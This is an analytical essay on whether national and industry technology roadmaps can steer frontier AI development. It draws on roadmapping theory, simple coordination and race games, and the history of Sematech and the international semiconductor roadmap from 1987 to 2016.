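# Can national and industry roadmaps steer frontier AI development?

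## What a technology roadmap is and how it might steer

A technology roadmap is a published, dated plan of what a technology needs, written or endorsed by the people who would have to carry it out. It consists largely of milestones, which are stated results with either a date or a condition that triggers them. Electronics and aerospace companies drew up early roadmaps to align their research with their future products. Industry associations and governments later adopted the method for whole fields, such as computer chips and energy. Governments and AI companies now publish dated plans for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such a plan may change what a field does or just record what the field was going to do anyway, and the two can be hard to tell apart afterwards.

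### What goes into a roadmap

*Fundamentals of Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia and Bray, 1997), a guide for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, explains the method with the example of a fuel-efficient car. The planners start from a need (a car that uses less fuel) and leave the solution open (lighter materials, say). They turn the need into measurable requirements with dates, such as 60 miles per gallon by 2000 and 80 by 2005. Next they list the technology areas that could contribute, such as materials, engine controls and sensors, and set targets for each. If reaching 80 miles per gallon requires the engine to readjust every few milliseconds, the control chip has to reach a certain speed by a certain year. For each target, the planners compare rival technologies, estimate when each will mature, and set decision points for choosing or dropping them. Finally, they recommend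 which technologies to pursue. Budgets and project plans come later, usually from the participants.

Industry roadmaps typically cover at least the next 10 to 15 years, with intermediate points every three to five years. Garcia and Bray insist that leadership come from the group that will do the work. For an industry roadmap, this means the industry, with customers, suppliers, universities and government taking part. They warn that the finished roadmap may go unused without the support of those who control the money.

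A company can write a roadmap for its own products, or an industry can write one for the needs its members share. Garcia's *Introduction to technology roadmapping* summarises the industry version as common performance targets, the alternatives and milestones for meeting them, and a common path for research. Most roadmaps are product roadmaps, which begin with what a future product must do. An emerging-technology roadmap forecasts the progress of a single technology and compares a company's position with that of its competitors. The US Department of Energy has also used issue-oriented roadmaps in its environmental restoration and waste programme, where planners listed the problems at each site and used the lists in budgeting.

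Histories of roadmapping usually begin at Motorola, the American electronics company, whose practice Willyard and McClees described in 1987 in the first journal article on the subject. Motorola's product roadmap was a file with eight parts. One charted planned products and the technologies behind them along a timeline. Another, the "minority report", presented senior managers with any promising idea that lacked a consensus or a persuasive advocate. Motorola's first published roadmap was for car radios and covered the next ten years, according to the University of Cambridge (2020). Robert Galvin, who had run the company, later recommended the method to scientists in *Science Roadmaps*, an editorial in the journal *Science*. Galvin (1998) defined a roadmap as an "extended look at the future of a chosen field of inquiry", drawn from the collective knowledge and imagination of the people driving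 it.

Kerr and Phaal show in *Technology roadmapping* that the practice is older than this account implies. They found a 1963 chart that its presenters at NASA, the US space agency, called "a coarse roadmap of space missions". Its nine boxes ran from uncrewed flights in Earth orbit to crewed operations on the planets. The chart had no dates, but in the accompanying talk the presenters put a lunar base in the second half of the 1970s. No base followed, even though the agency that drew the chart was the one that would have built it.

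### Forecasts, strategies, standards and laws

Galvin's definition would also fit a good forecast. But a forecast estimates what will happen, while a roadmap sets out what somebody has to achieve for a chosen result to follow. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2007), the chip industry's shared plan, describes itself as less a forecast than a guide to where research should focus. Its tables give figures for future years and colour each by how ready the industry is to meet it. Red means that nobody knows how to manufacture what the figure requires. The ITRS tells readers to take red figures as warnings and says that treating them as sure to come true "would be a serious mistake".

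The distinction between a roadmap and a strategy paper is less sharp. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Energy Technology Roadmaps* (2014), calls a roadmap a specialised type of strategic plan. A roadmap links goals to dated milestones, milestones to obstacles, and obstacles to prioritised actions, so that a reader can trace any project back to the goal it serves. A strategy paper can declare that a country will lead in some technology without setting out those links. Kerr and Phaal report that a working group of European industrial research managers, whose 27 member companies included Philips and Siemens, treated time as the main parameter of a roadmap. By that standard, even a detailed plan is not a roadmap if it has no time dimension.

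A standard, unlike a roadmap, fixes how to do or measure something each time it comes up. Electropedia's entry *standard* (2013) gives the definition that international standards bodies use: a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. A roadmap may schedule the writing of a standard, and a regulator may then require firms to follow it, but until then the roadmap has no such force. A law binds people who never agreed to it and sets consequences for disobeying it. The ITRS committee also said explicitly that taking part committed no company to meeting the targets, and that nobody should use them as a basis for legal claims.

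### Four ways to change behaviour

A roadmap that binds nobody can still influence what people do, partly by sharing information. A firm that plans alone has to guess what other firms' laboratories are doing. Garcia and Bray argue that firms that pool their views of future needs can avoid duplicating some research while underfunding other necessary technology. The red cells in the ITRS tables also showed people outside the industry, such as university groups, where a breakthrough would matter. But firms limit what they share. Garcia and Bray note that American chipmakers cooperated on manufacturing technology, where they had common needs, and continued to compete on chip designs.

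A roadmap can also align investments that are useless without each other. A new machine for printing circuits onto silicon needs matching stencils, light-sensitive coatings and measuring instruments. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004), written from inside Sematech, a research consortium of American chipmakers and the US government, describes an early workshop where participants planned all of these together for each printing technique. They had to settle their plans early because the machines took so long to develop. Coating makers and machine makers each have good reason to wait if they doubt the other will deliver, and a shared date gives both a reason to start.

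A roadmap can influence firms by creating expectations about what their rivals will do. When a firm reads that the industry should reach some level of performance in a given year, it assumes its competitors will do so and sets its own schedule to keep up. Its competitors reason the same way. The ITRS committee accepted that its roadmap was "to a certain extent" a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies had benchmarked each other against it. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, is also reputed to be self-fulfilling. Because this rivalry tends to speed up development, publishing a date for a new AI ability could hasten something a safety planner would prefer to delay.

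The last mechanism is accountability. A dated target gives funders and regulators something to hold people to. Spencer and Seidel report that the US government used the American chip roadmap to help set its priorities for semiconductor research. The IEA recommends indicators for tracking progress against each milestone, and says the true measure of a roadmap is whether anyone implements it and achieves the intended result. Accountability depends on someone outside the plan who checks progress and can withhold money or permission. Companies can freely endorse an ambitious target when nothing happens if they miss it, but a penalty gives the people writing the plan a reason to choose an easier one.

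### Coordination problems and races

How much a published plan can influence the parties by itself depends on what they would gain by ignoring it. Two small games with invented numbers illustrate this.

In a coordination problem, each party wants to match the other and lacks only a shared plan. Suppose a machine maker and a coatings maker must each choose a launch year, and each gains 3 if they choose the same year and nothing otherwise. If they pick at random from five possible years, they match one time in five, so each can expect to gain 3 × 1/5 = 0.6. Then an industry association publishes a plan that names one year. A firm that expects the other to follow the plan gains 3 by following it and 0 by departing from it, so it follows without enforcement. This holds even if the published year isn't the best one. If matching in some other year were worth 4 to each firm, a firm that switched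 alone would still get nothing, so both would stay with the plan and gain 3.

In a race, each party gains by moving faster or spending less on safety, whatever the others do. Suppose two developers can each wait until some safety work is finished or go ahead without it. The first number in each cell is developer A's gain, and the second is developer B's.

| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
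| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A goes ahead** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by going ahead and 3 by holding back. If B goes ahead, A gets 1 by going ahead and 0 by holding back. Going ahead is better by 1 either way, and B faces the same payoffs, so both go ahead and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. A plan stating that both will hold back until a certain date doesn't change the payoffs in the table, so it doesn't change the outcome.

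A penalty does change the numbers. Let *d* be the chance that someone detects a developer going ahead, and *F* the penalty that follows, in the same units as the gains. Going ahead against a rival who holds back now brings 4 − *dF* on average, against 3 for holding back. Holding back is the better choice when

3 > 4 − *dF*, that is, when *dF* > 1.

If the rival goes ahead, holding back pays more when 0 > 1 − *dF*, which is the same condition. The chance of detection times the penalty must exceed the gain of 1 from defecting. With a penalty of 2, inspectors have to catch more than half of all violations. If they catch one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 10, and if they catch none, no penalty is large enough. If inspectors also wrongly penalise a developer that held back, with chance *e*, the condition becomes (*d* − *e*)*F* > 1, which requires a larger penalty or better detection.

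The penalty can be the end of the other developer's restraint rather than a fine. If the same two developers face this choice every year, and each stops holding back for good once it catches the other going ahead, a developer that cheats gains 1 once and then loses 2 (3 minus 1) in every later year. That can deter both if each can see what the other is doing and cares enough about later years. A roadmap can help by defining what counts as going ahead and arranging for someone to check, but the penalty itself has to come from a government, a customer, an insurer or the other developer.

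In real situations, the payoffs are not given, and the most important one, the payoff for defecting alone, is often disputed. If it is 2 instead of 4, perhaps because an accident would hurt the developer that caused it, holding back becomes the best reply to a rival who holds back. The race then becomes a problem of trust, in which each developer does better by holding back as long as it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. A credible public plan could supply that confidence.

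### Terms for frontier AI

A frontier AI model gets its abilities from training, in which computers adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it performs well on very large amounts of text and other data. Developers don't write these abilities in by hand, so they have to test a new model to learn what it can do. *Compute* is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models. An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which stronger safeguards should apply, such as the ability to give a beginner real help in making a biological weapon. Several developers have published a *safety framework*, a policy stating which capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.

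These terms fit the two games fairly closely. Much of building compute is a coordination problem, because a data centre without chips or a power connection earns nothing. A capability threshold is a milestone defined by a condition instead of a date. Evaluations provide part of the detection needed in a race, and some proposals for *pacing* (deliberately slowing or staging AI development so that safety work can keep up) would add the penalty.

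### What would have happened without the plan

Meeting every milestone in a roadmap does not prove that the roadmap steered the field. Kostoff (2003), in *Science and Technology Text Mining*, imagines a roadmap for high-density batteries that researchers follow faithfully for fifteen years, reaching every goal. The plan may have been excellent, or the planners may have cautiously set targets well below what the technology allowed. Kostoff is concerned with the plan's quality, but its effect is also uncertain, because the field might have reached the same easy targets without it. Missed targets do not settle the question either, since a field that falls short of an ambitious plan may still have gone further than it would have with no plan at all.

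To judge whether a roadmap steered development, we have to estimate what would probably have happened without it. The way people make roadmaps makes this difficult. Garcia and Bray want the plan to come from those who will carry it out, with good reason, but those people already know what they intend to build. If the plan lists their existing intentions, it will look very successful even if it changed nothing.

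A few kinds of evidence can separate the two. The most direct is a dated, documented decision, such as a budget line, a purchase or a policy change, in which people departed from their earlier plans after the roadmap was published and gave it as their reason. Where possible, it also helps to compare the result with a similar industry or country that had no such roadmap, or with the field's own pace in the years before. The case for steering is weaker when the change began before the roadmap appeared, or when a new law, a price shock or a rival's breakthrough at the same time would explain the result equally well.

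Testimony from participants is weaker evidence. Kerr and Phaal quote a 2004 article in which Richey and Grinnell credit Motorola's common roadmapping processes and tools with more than half a billion dollars of benefit to the company over the years. The figure comes from "roadmapping models", so it is evidence of an effect only to the extent that those models include a sound estimate of what Motorola would have earned if its managers had planned another way.

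## How American chipmakers planned together, 1987–1998

The chip industry's roadmap began as an American response to Japanese competition. Rival chipmakers worked out together what their factories would need over the next 15 years and published the result. Chip manufacturing sped up in the same decade, but several other things could also explain that.

### Moore's law and the suppliers behind it

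The industry already had a rough timetable. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Fairchild and later of Intel, published a short article on the cheapest way to make chips. Processing a wafer, the thin round slice of silicon on which chips are made, costs about the same however many components it carries. Packing more components onto each chip therefore makes each component cheaper, until so many chips come out defective that the cost rises again. Moore found that the number of components per chip that made each one cheapest had been doubling every year, and forecast that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling about every two years. The roadmap's planners later used a version in which complexity quadruples every three years, or doubles every 18 months.

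Much of this growth came from shrinking the transistors, the switches that do a chip's work. A transistor that is 30% smaller on each side takes up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so twice as many fit in the same space. Each such step is a technology node, or generation of chip manufacturing. In the 1990s engineers named nodes after the size of the smallest features on the chip, such as 0.35 and then 0.25 micrometres. A micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre, and 0.25 micrometres is 250 nanometres.

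No chipmaker could shrink the features on its chips by itself. A factory builds a chip in layers. For each layer, it deposits a material, prints a pattern on it with light (lithography), etches away the unneeded material, then cleans and inspects the wafer. Separate companies sell the machines, chemicals and instruments for these steps. When the features shrink, the printing machine has to draw finer lines and the etching machine has to cut them cleanly. Specks of dirt that used to be harmless now ruin a chip, so the cleaning and inspection equipment has to improve as well. If any one machine, chemical or instrument isn't ready, it can hold up the whole factory.

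### Sematech

By 1985, Japanese companies made 92% of the DRAMs (the standard memory chips in computers) sold in the United States, according to *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (Gargini, 2023). Gargini, a former Intel executive who later chaired the international roadmap, attributes their success to better equipment and fewer defects. Japan's government and chipmakers had also run joint research projects in the late 1970s, which most observers thought had helped. In 1987 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, warned that the decline of American chipmakers threatened national security.

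That August, American chipmakers set up a research consortium called Sematech, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology". It had 14 founding members, including IBM, Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments. Sematech's budget was roughly $200 million a year, and the Defense Department paid about half. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also lent about 220 of the 400 technical employees at the site in Austin, Texas. Sematech did not design or sell chips, and it admitted only American-owned companies.

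Sematech's members first donated manufacturing processes for memory chips, but Gargini recalls that "nothing ever came of it", because no company wanted to hand its real secrets to the others. Around 1990 the consortium shifted its focus to the companies that supplied its members with equipment. Projects with these suppliers took about $130 million of its $233 million budget in 1991, up from less than $30 million two years earlier, according to figures cited in *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996). This suited most members better, since they could improve the machines they all bought without revealing how they used them. But three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that Sematech had been founded to develop processes for advanced chips and was now giving cash to equipment makers.

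### From workshops to a national plan

The roadmaps began while Sematech was still being formed. Spencer and Seidel report that about 20 planners from its future members organised a series of workshops between June 1987 and March 1988. The first workshop, in Monterey, California, compared American manufacturing with its foreign competition and chose topics for about 30 more, from lithography and etching to factory design and packaging. The goal was to make American manufacturing competitive again by 1990–1993.

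These workshops supplied the basis for Sematech's first five-year plan, including its staffing, budget and sequence of chip generations. One group concluded that chips with more than two layers of metal wiring would need a way to flatten the insulation between the layers, and Sematech then concentrated on a polishing technique that did this. By the end of 1993, Sematech had demonstrated equipment for making chips with 0.35-micrometre features, as planned. The planners were less successful at predicting which methods chipmakers would use. The lithography group listed X-rays among its options for 0.35 micrometres and did not foresee that chipmakers could extend an existing optical method to features that small. The industry did not settle on the optical method until 1994.

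The federal government then tried to set a faster pace. Congress had created a National Advisory Committee on Semiconductors in 1988. In April 1991 its technology committee and the White House science office held a workshop called Microtech 2000, with nearly 100 people from chipmakers, suppliers, universities and government. They considered whether American companies could make chips with 0.12-micrometre features by 2000, about one generation ahead of existing forecasts, and drew up a schedule for doing so. Chipmakers who read the workshop's report generally agreed that the technology could move faster, but many doubted that moving faster would pay for itself.

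The committee was due to close in 1992, and it asked the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, to carry on its work. The association put Moore, then chairman of Intel, in charge of a technology committee. In the association's own schedule, the companies that would have to pay for the new factories moved the date for 0.12 micrometres from 2000, the year given in the government-sponsored plan, to 2004.

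### The 1992 roadmap

Moore chaired the workshop that produced this schedule and gave its opening address. Before the workshop, the organisers divided the work among 11 technical groups, which covered manufacturing steps such as lithography and the wiring between transistors, as well as chip design, packaging, factories, and environment and safety. The organisers also drafted a table of what chips should look like in each generation up to 2007, mostly by extending historical trends. The groups used this table to draft their chapters, which they then revised with their members. The organisers then circulated a revised draft and marked the unresolved issues.

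About 200 people from industry, universities and government met for three days in Irving, Texas, in November 1992. They alternated between separate group meetings and joint sessions, because one group's plans could disrupt another's. The lithography group, for example, had to check its plans with the people responsible for wiring and materials. The groups continued until they agreed or the final session began, when anyone could challenge what remained. The association published the results in 1993 and distributed them free worldwide.

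The planners also made production cost a main target, which Spencer and Seidel describe as a first for an industry roadmap. They set a target cost for processing each square centimetre of wafer and divided it among the manufacturing steps. Lithography got 35%, metal layers and etching 25%, cleaning 20%, furnaces and implanting (which adds other atoms to the silicon) 15%, and measurement 5%. The budget excluded design, testing and packaging. The first three rows below come from the 1992 table, and the last is 35% of the row above it.

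| | 1992 | 1995 | 1998 | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest feature (micrometres) | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Bits per DRAM chip | 16 million | 64 million | 256 million | 1 billion | 4 billion | 16 billion |
| Wafer processing cost per cm² | $4.00 | $3.90 | $3.80 | $3.70 | $3.60 | $3.50 |
| Lithography's 35% share | $1.40 | $1.37 | $1.33 | $1.30 | $1.26 | $1.23 |

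A company that made lithography machines could use the cost row to estimate its customers' budgets. A wafer 200 millimetres across has an area of about 314 square centimetres, so at $1.40 per square centimetre, a chipmaker could spend about $440 on all the lithography for one wafer in 1992. If lithography kept its 35% share of the cost, that would fall to about $385 by 2007, while the lines became five times finer. The supplier could therefore see 15 years ahead that customers would not pay more per wafer for finer printing. A more expensive machine would have to process more wafers or save money elsewhere.

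The same row shows why the industry cared so much about keeping wafer costs flat. The table put the area of a DRAM chip at 132 square millimetres in 1992 and 1,000 in 2007. Processing one chip would therefore cost about $5.30 in 1992 and $35 in 2007, but the later chip would hold 1,000 times as many bits. Leaving aside defects, testing and packaging, the cost per bit would fall about 150-fold, or nearly 30% a year. That matches the industry's rate of improvement over the previous decades, so the planners were asking suppliers to maintain it.

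The groups also found that the industry was spending too little on chip design, testing and packaging compared with manufacturing. Sematech's board responded within a year, ordering new programmes in those areas in 1993. This is the best evidence that the 1992 roadmap changed what anybody did, though it comes from insiders. Spencer ran Sematech, and Seidel chaired the 1992 working group on wiring.

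Almost 300 people took part in the 1994 revision, which extended the table to 2010. The organisers again assumed that Moore's law would hold for 15 years. Many experts doubted it, but the participants could not agree on when or how progress would slow, so they kept the trend. The industry also converged on a wafer size. The 1992 table had given a range of 200 to 400 millimetres for future wafers, while the 1994 revision specified 300 millimetres for the 0.18- and 0.13-micrometre generations. Suppliers needed a single size to build for because every machine in a factory has to handle the same wafers.

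### The law that let competitors meet

Competitors who discuss when each of them will introduce new technology would usually have reason to worry about antitrust law, which forbids companies to conspire against competition. They could, for example, agree not to hurry. Flamm (2009) notes in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* that antitrust authorities might normally be suspicious of such close coordination.

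Congress had reduced the antitrust risk three years before Sematech began. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 partially exempted research consortia from antitrust law if they registered with the government. The exemption covered joint research but not companies' ordinary dealings with each other. Sematech registered, and the roadmap developed under the law's protection. Flamm argues that the law also helped when the roadmap became international in 1998, because other countries tend to follow the American lead on antitrust. It is unclear whether chipmakers would have met without the law, but their lawyers would have had a strong reason to object. AI companies that want to agree on safety measures face a similar antitrust risk.

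### Did the consortium save money?

In the best-known statistical study of Sematech, Irwin and Klenow examined how membership affected companies' spending on research and development (R&D). They contrasted two possible effects. The consortium might raise spending by committing members to research they would otherwise have left to others because competitors would share the benefits. It might instead lower spending by letting members share work that each was already doing. For example, if 14 companies each spend $1 million testing the same machine, one joint test saves them $13 million and they learn just as much.

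They collected the accounts of 71 American companies listed as chipmakers, including six of Sematech's 14 members, for the years 1970 to 1993. This gave them 689 yearly observations, to which they fitted an equation of this form:

R&D ÷ sales = *a* × membership + *b* × (last year's R&D ÷ sales) + company, year and age effects

Membership is 1 if the company belonged to Sematech that year and 0 otherwise, so *a* measures the difference that membership made. The company effects allow for some firms always spending more than others. The year effects remove anything that affected all firms at once, such as a recession.

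Irwin and Klenow estimated that *a* lay between about −1.0 and −1.8 percentage points. Applying a value of −1.4 to the members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion, they calculated that Sematech had cut members' research spending by about $300 million a year. They concluded that members had saved mainly by avoiding duplicated work, which companies have a strong incentive to do without a subsidy. Their results on profits, investment and productivity were much less clear. They also warned against crediting Sematech with the American industry's recovery, because the dollar had fallen, a trade agreement had restrained Japanese competition and demand had shifted from memory chips to microprocessors.

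In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang (2003) re-examined Irwin and Klenow's data and found serious errors. Irwin and Klenow had swapped two sets of results, so the figures labelled as shares of sales were shares of assets. Once this was corrected, the estimate that counted every company equally was −0.01, or almost no effect, instead of the printed −1.04. The estimate that gave larger companies more weight stayed at −1.53. Twelve of the 71 companies in the data did not make chips.

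Flamm and Wang then added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998, but the answer became less certain. Among manufacturers with a broad range of chips, the group that included all the members, the estimate was +1.2 points when every company counted equally and −2.3 when larger ones counted more. They concluded that the data overall "seem to suggest" that members' spending fell somewhat, but that the equation did not describe the industry well.

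They also rejected the conclusion about subsidies. Sharing can increase research as well as reduce it. Suppose two companies each need to complete three preliminary projects before starting a product, and the total cost is too high for either. If they split the preliminary work, both products may become worth developing. Lower spending may also mean that companies are learning the same things for less. Flamm and Wang thought the firmest evidence in Sematech's favour was that its members kept paying after the federal subsidy ended in 1996. This shows that the members valued Sematech, but not whether the public got its money's worth.

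Neither study measures the roadmap's effect. Both compare members of Sematech with non-members, but anyone could read the roadmap for free. If it changed research across the whole industry, the year effects in the equation would absorb the change and *a* would not reflect it. Irwin and Klenow's data also end in 1993, only a year after the Irving workshop. Research spending is also a poor measure of whether a roadmap works, since a good one might leave total spending unchanged but get the different pieces finished at the same time.

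### From three years to two

A change in the pace of manufacturing would be more direct evidence. When Spencer reorganised Sematech in 1992, it adopted the goal of cutting the time between technology nodes from three years to two. Each new node halves the area of a transistor, so the shorter cycle would produce three halvings in six years instead of two.

The 1994 roadmap still scheduled a new node every three years, with 250 nanometres due in 1998. Chipmakers brought that node into production a year early. The 1997 roadmap kept up the faster pace by scheduling the following nodes two years apart. That put the 130-nanometre node in 2001, three years ahead of the node closest in size in the 1992 table and only a year behind the Microtech 2000 schedule, which chipmakers had thought too expensive.

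Flamm gives the planners much of the credit. Companies could already estimate their competitors' likely pace from Moore's law, but that did not get dozens of separate technologies ready on time. Chipmakers and suppliers used the roadmap process to identify which technologies a new generation needed, agree on when each was due, and put more research into those most likely to delay the rest. A faster cycle depends on this coordination because chipmakers can move only as fast as their slowest supplier.

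The speed-up helped lower microprocessor prices. Flamm found that, adjusted for quality, these prices fell by about 40% a year from 1991 to 1995 and 62% a year from 1995 to 1999. Cheaper manufacturing accounted for about half of the decline in the 1990s, and the shorter cycle accounted for between a sixth and a third of that half, or roughly 8 to 17% of the whole decline. These figures estimate the economic value of the speed-up but don't show what caused it.

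Flamm accepts that the roadmap was not the only cause. Global competition was growing, and companies had good reason to bring out new technology sooner with or without the roadmap. Flamm also helped devise the US government's policy of opening Sematech to foreign companies, so he is not a neutral observer.

Gargini dates the faster pace to 1989, three years before the Irving workshop, when Intel decided to speed up both its products and its manufacturing. It was then about four years behind the Japanese in manufacturing technology. Its factories had been adjusting each new process after the development team handed it over, and Intel now required them to copy it exactly. This saved about a year and brought the company to a two-year cycle. Gargini worked at Intel and was recalling this more than thirty years later. Also, a company that is catching up can move faster than one at the front. But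 if the account is right, one of the industry's most important customers chose the faster pace before there was a national roadmap.

The order of events also suggests that the published roadmap did not cause the speed-up. A supplier that relied on the 1994 table would have had its 250-nanometre equipment ready for 1998, a year too late, and the two-year cycle entered the roadmap only after companies had begun to achieve it. Companies may still have treated the published dates as targets to beat. The meetings behind the roadmap may have mattered more, because suppliers could learn there that their customers wanted the next generation sooner. This is hard to test because there is no similar industry without a roadmap, and chipmakers in other countries are a poor comparison because they could read the American one. The planning probably helped companies carry out a speed-up that competition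 had already made attractive, but nobody has measured how much it added.

The roadmap did not give chipmakers a way to slow down again. New factories and research were so expensive that many in the industry later wanted to return to a three-year cycle, and later roadmaps tentatively scheduled one for future years, but companies mostly kept to two years. They were in a race in the sense used earlier. Flamm explains that a company gains no advantage by slowing down if the others slow down too, and may lose heavily if they don't.

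### Intel's interest in the roadmap

Some companies had more to gain from the faster pace than others. Intel could keep to Moore's law only if other companies developed the materials and equipment in time, as the historian Lécuyer (2020) points out in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*. Drawing on Moore's papers and on interviews, Lécuyer argues that Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry for this reason. They then established the national roadmap, and later the international one, to set the direction and speed of other companies' work. In Lécuyer's view, their skilful management of the roadmaps strengthened Intel considerably and helped it dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

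The roadmap helped suppliers, who needed to know what their largest customers would buy, and other chipmakers, who could use the same equipment. But a company that helps set its dates can favor ones that suit its own plans, and weaker competitors then have to find the money to keep up. Working groups that decide by consensus offer some protection, because other members would resist a date that only one company could meet.

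Intel's success is also weak evidence for the power of the roadmap. By 1993 Intel had overtaken the Japanese company NEC to become the world's largest chipmaker by revenue. The first national roadmap came out that year, too late to explain Intel's rise, though it may have helped the company keep its lead. Gargini credits Intel's success mostly to how quickly it brought out new microprocessors, and says it trailed in manufacturing technology throughout the 1990s.

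## The international chip roadmap and its end, 1998–2016

In April 1998 the Semiconductor Industry Association invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join its roadmap, which became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). Foreign companies attended as observers that year and participated fully from 1999, according to the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004). By then suppliers in many countries made the best equipment and materials, so a purely American plan left out companies it depended on. Khan's dissertation, *Scaling Moore's Wall* (2017), cites Gargini's recollection that the first joint edition revised more than half of the previous figures.

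### Revisions and red bricks

Industry associations from the five regions sponsored the ITRS. *A high-level view* (Gargini and Doering, 2002) reports that they published a new edition in odd years and updated its tables in even years, and that more than 800 experts worked on the 2001 edition. For each subject, such as lithography, regional groups sent representatives to an international group that wrote the chapter. These groups tended to be cautious. To counter this, the planners based the main table partly on the industry's historical rate of improvement, as a "top-down business incentive" (Allan, *Semiconductor Technology ITRS Roadmap*), so the targets were partly forecasts and partly demands.

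The tables colored a requirement's cell white if manufacturers already had a solution, yellow if they knew of one but had not yet readied it for production, and red if nobody knew how to meet the requirement. A block of red cells became known as a "red brick wall".

One such wall concerned the thin insulating layer that separates a transistor's gate from the current it switches on and off. This layer has to get thinner as the transistor shrinks. The 2001 edition called for a layer equivalent to 1.2–1.5 nanometres of silicon dioxide in 2002 and 0.8–1.3 in 2005, when the red cells began. A silicon dioxide layer of 0.8 nanometres is less than three atoms thick, and electrons leak straight through it. A thicker layer of another material could have the same electrical effect, but nobody knew whether any such material was reliable enough.

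Gargini recalls that Sematech declined to build prototypes in 2000 but agreed to pay $12 million for a three-year project at IMEC, then a little-known research centre in Belgium. Chipmakers began manufacturing with a new insulator in 2007. This is fairly good evidence that the roadmap influenced research, although it comes from the man who chaired the roadmap. The ITRS added a date and an international audience to a problem that was already known. A Caltech professor had calculated in 1971 that thin insulation would leak, and Moore had been asking since 1991 what the industry would do about it.

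Kyu points out in *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps* that no person or organisation had the job of meeting the ITRS milestones, and concludes that the roadmap's effect on the industry is hard to demonstrate. Its effect on individual companies and countries is even less clear. Japan, for example, helped write the ITRS and led in much of the technology, but its share of the world chip market kept falling.

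### Forecasts and outcomes

At first the planners underestimated the pace of progress. In 1999 they expected the 130-nanometre node in 2002 and the 100-nanometre node in 2005. By the next edition of the roadmap, the 130-nanometre node had already arrived, and they moved the 100-nanometre node up to 2003.

Their later errors were in both directions, as Kyu's comparison of targets for DRAM memory chips shows. The figures are the area, in square nanometres, of the cell that stores one bit.

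| Edition | Target for 2013 | Target for 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 4,100 | – |
| 2003 | 6,100 | 2,500 |
| 2005 | 6,100 | 2,400 |
| 2007 | 6,100 | 2,400 |
| 2009 | 3,840 | 1,300 |
| 2011 | 3,140 | 1,300 |
| 2013 | 4,700 | 1,600 |
| 2017 (successor roadmap) | – | 2,650 |

Regular revision of the roadmap corrected some errors and introduced others. The 2001 target for 2013 was within about 15% of the figure that the planners published in 2013, and the 2003 target for 2017 was even closer. But after a breakthrough in transistor design around 2007, the planners sped up the schedule, and their 2009 target for 2017 was half the size that the industry could achieve. A supplier who relied on the 2009 edition would have been worse off than one who kept using the 2003 edition.

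The planners' worst forecast was for processor clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second. Khan reports that in the 2003 edition they forecast a rise from 2.98 gigahertz (billions of steps per second) in 2003 to 53.2 in 2018, or about 21% a year. According to Gargini, processors never got beyond 5 or 6 gigahertz, around a tenth of the forecast.

The cause was heat. The power a circuit uses for switching is proportional to

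*C* × *V*² × *f*

where *C* is its capacitance (the charge it has to move for each volt), *V* the voltage and *f* the clock speed. If engineers shrink a circuit by a factor *k* on each side and lower the voltage equally, *C* falls by *k*, *V*² falls by *k*² and *f* can rise by *k*. Each circuit then uses 1/*k*² as much power. Since *k*² as many circuits fit into the same area, the heat per square centimetre stays constant. But transistors leak current when they are supposed to be off if the voltage gets too low. When engineers could no longer reduce *V*, each smaller, faster circuit used as much power as the old one, so the heat per square centimetre grew by *k*², or doubled with every node.

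Engineers had predicted a power limit as early as 1989, and Gargini says an Intel processor reached it in 2003, the year of the 53-gigahertz forecast. In 2004 Intel cancelled its planned upgrades to single-core desktop processors and turned to chips with several slower processors working side by side. These chips speed up a program only if programmers can divide it into parts that run at the same time, which is often difficult or impossible. Software companies got no warning of this from the forecast, which could have misled them into postponing the work of dividing their programs. Neither Khan nor Gargini identifies a company that it misled.

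Extreme-ultraviolet lithography uses light with a shorter wavelength to print finer lines on chips. Robert Doering, the American delegate to the roadmap committee, said in a 2001 talk published by the National Research Council that a commercial machine might be ready by 2008 or earlier. Gargini says manufacturers introduced the technology in 2017. Khan found that year that companies still planned to use the older 193-nanometre light for their next node and perhaps the one after, so widespread use of extreme-ultraviolet light may have come later.

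In the meantime, chipmakers stretched the older method by printing through liquid and splitting each pattern into several exposures, which made manufacturing more expensive. From 2013 some companies presented data showing that the cost per transistor was rising at the newest nodes, although Intel said its own was still falling. The planners had identified the right successor but expected it too early. The mistake probably did less damage than the clock-speed forecast because chipmakers could keep improving their existing machines while they waited.

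**Larger wafers.** A wafer 450 millimetres across has 2.25 times the area of a 300-millimetre one, so a factory can process more than twice as many chips at once. American and Japanese companies agreed on standards for 300-millimetre wafers in 1997, and the industry later chose 450 as the next size. But the switch to 300 had raised the cost of a new factory from $600–800 million to $2–3 billion. Many chipmakers with about $1 billion in annual revenue could not afford that and began paying other companies to manufacture their designs, which left suppliers with fewer customers for the next change. The Global 450 Consortium stalled after Intel and Samsung withdrew. *Looking to the Future*, which compared old forecasts with current chips, noted that factories were still running 300-millimetre wafers in 2016. Any supplier that had invested early was left without buyers, because planners could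 set a common wafer size but could not guarantee orders for the machines.

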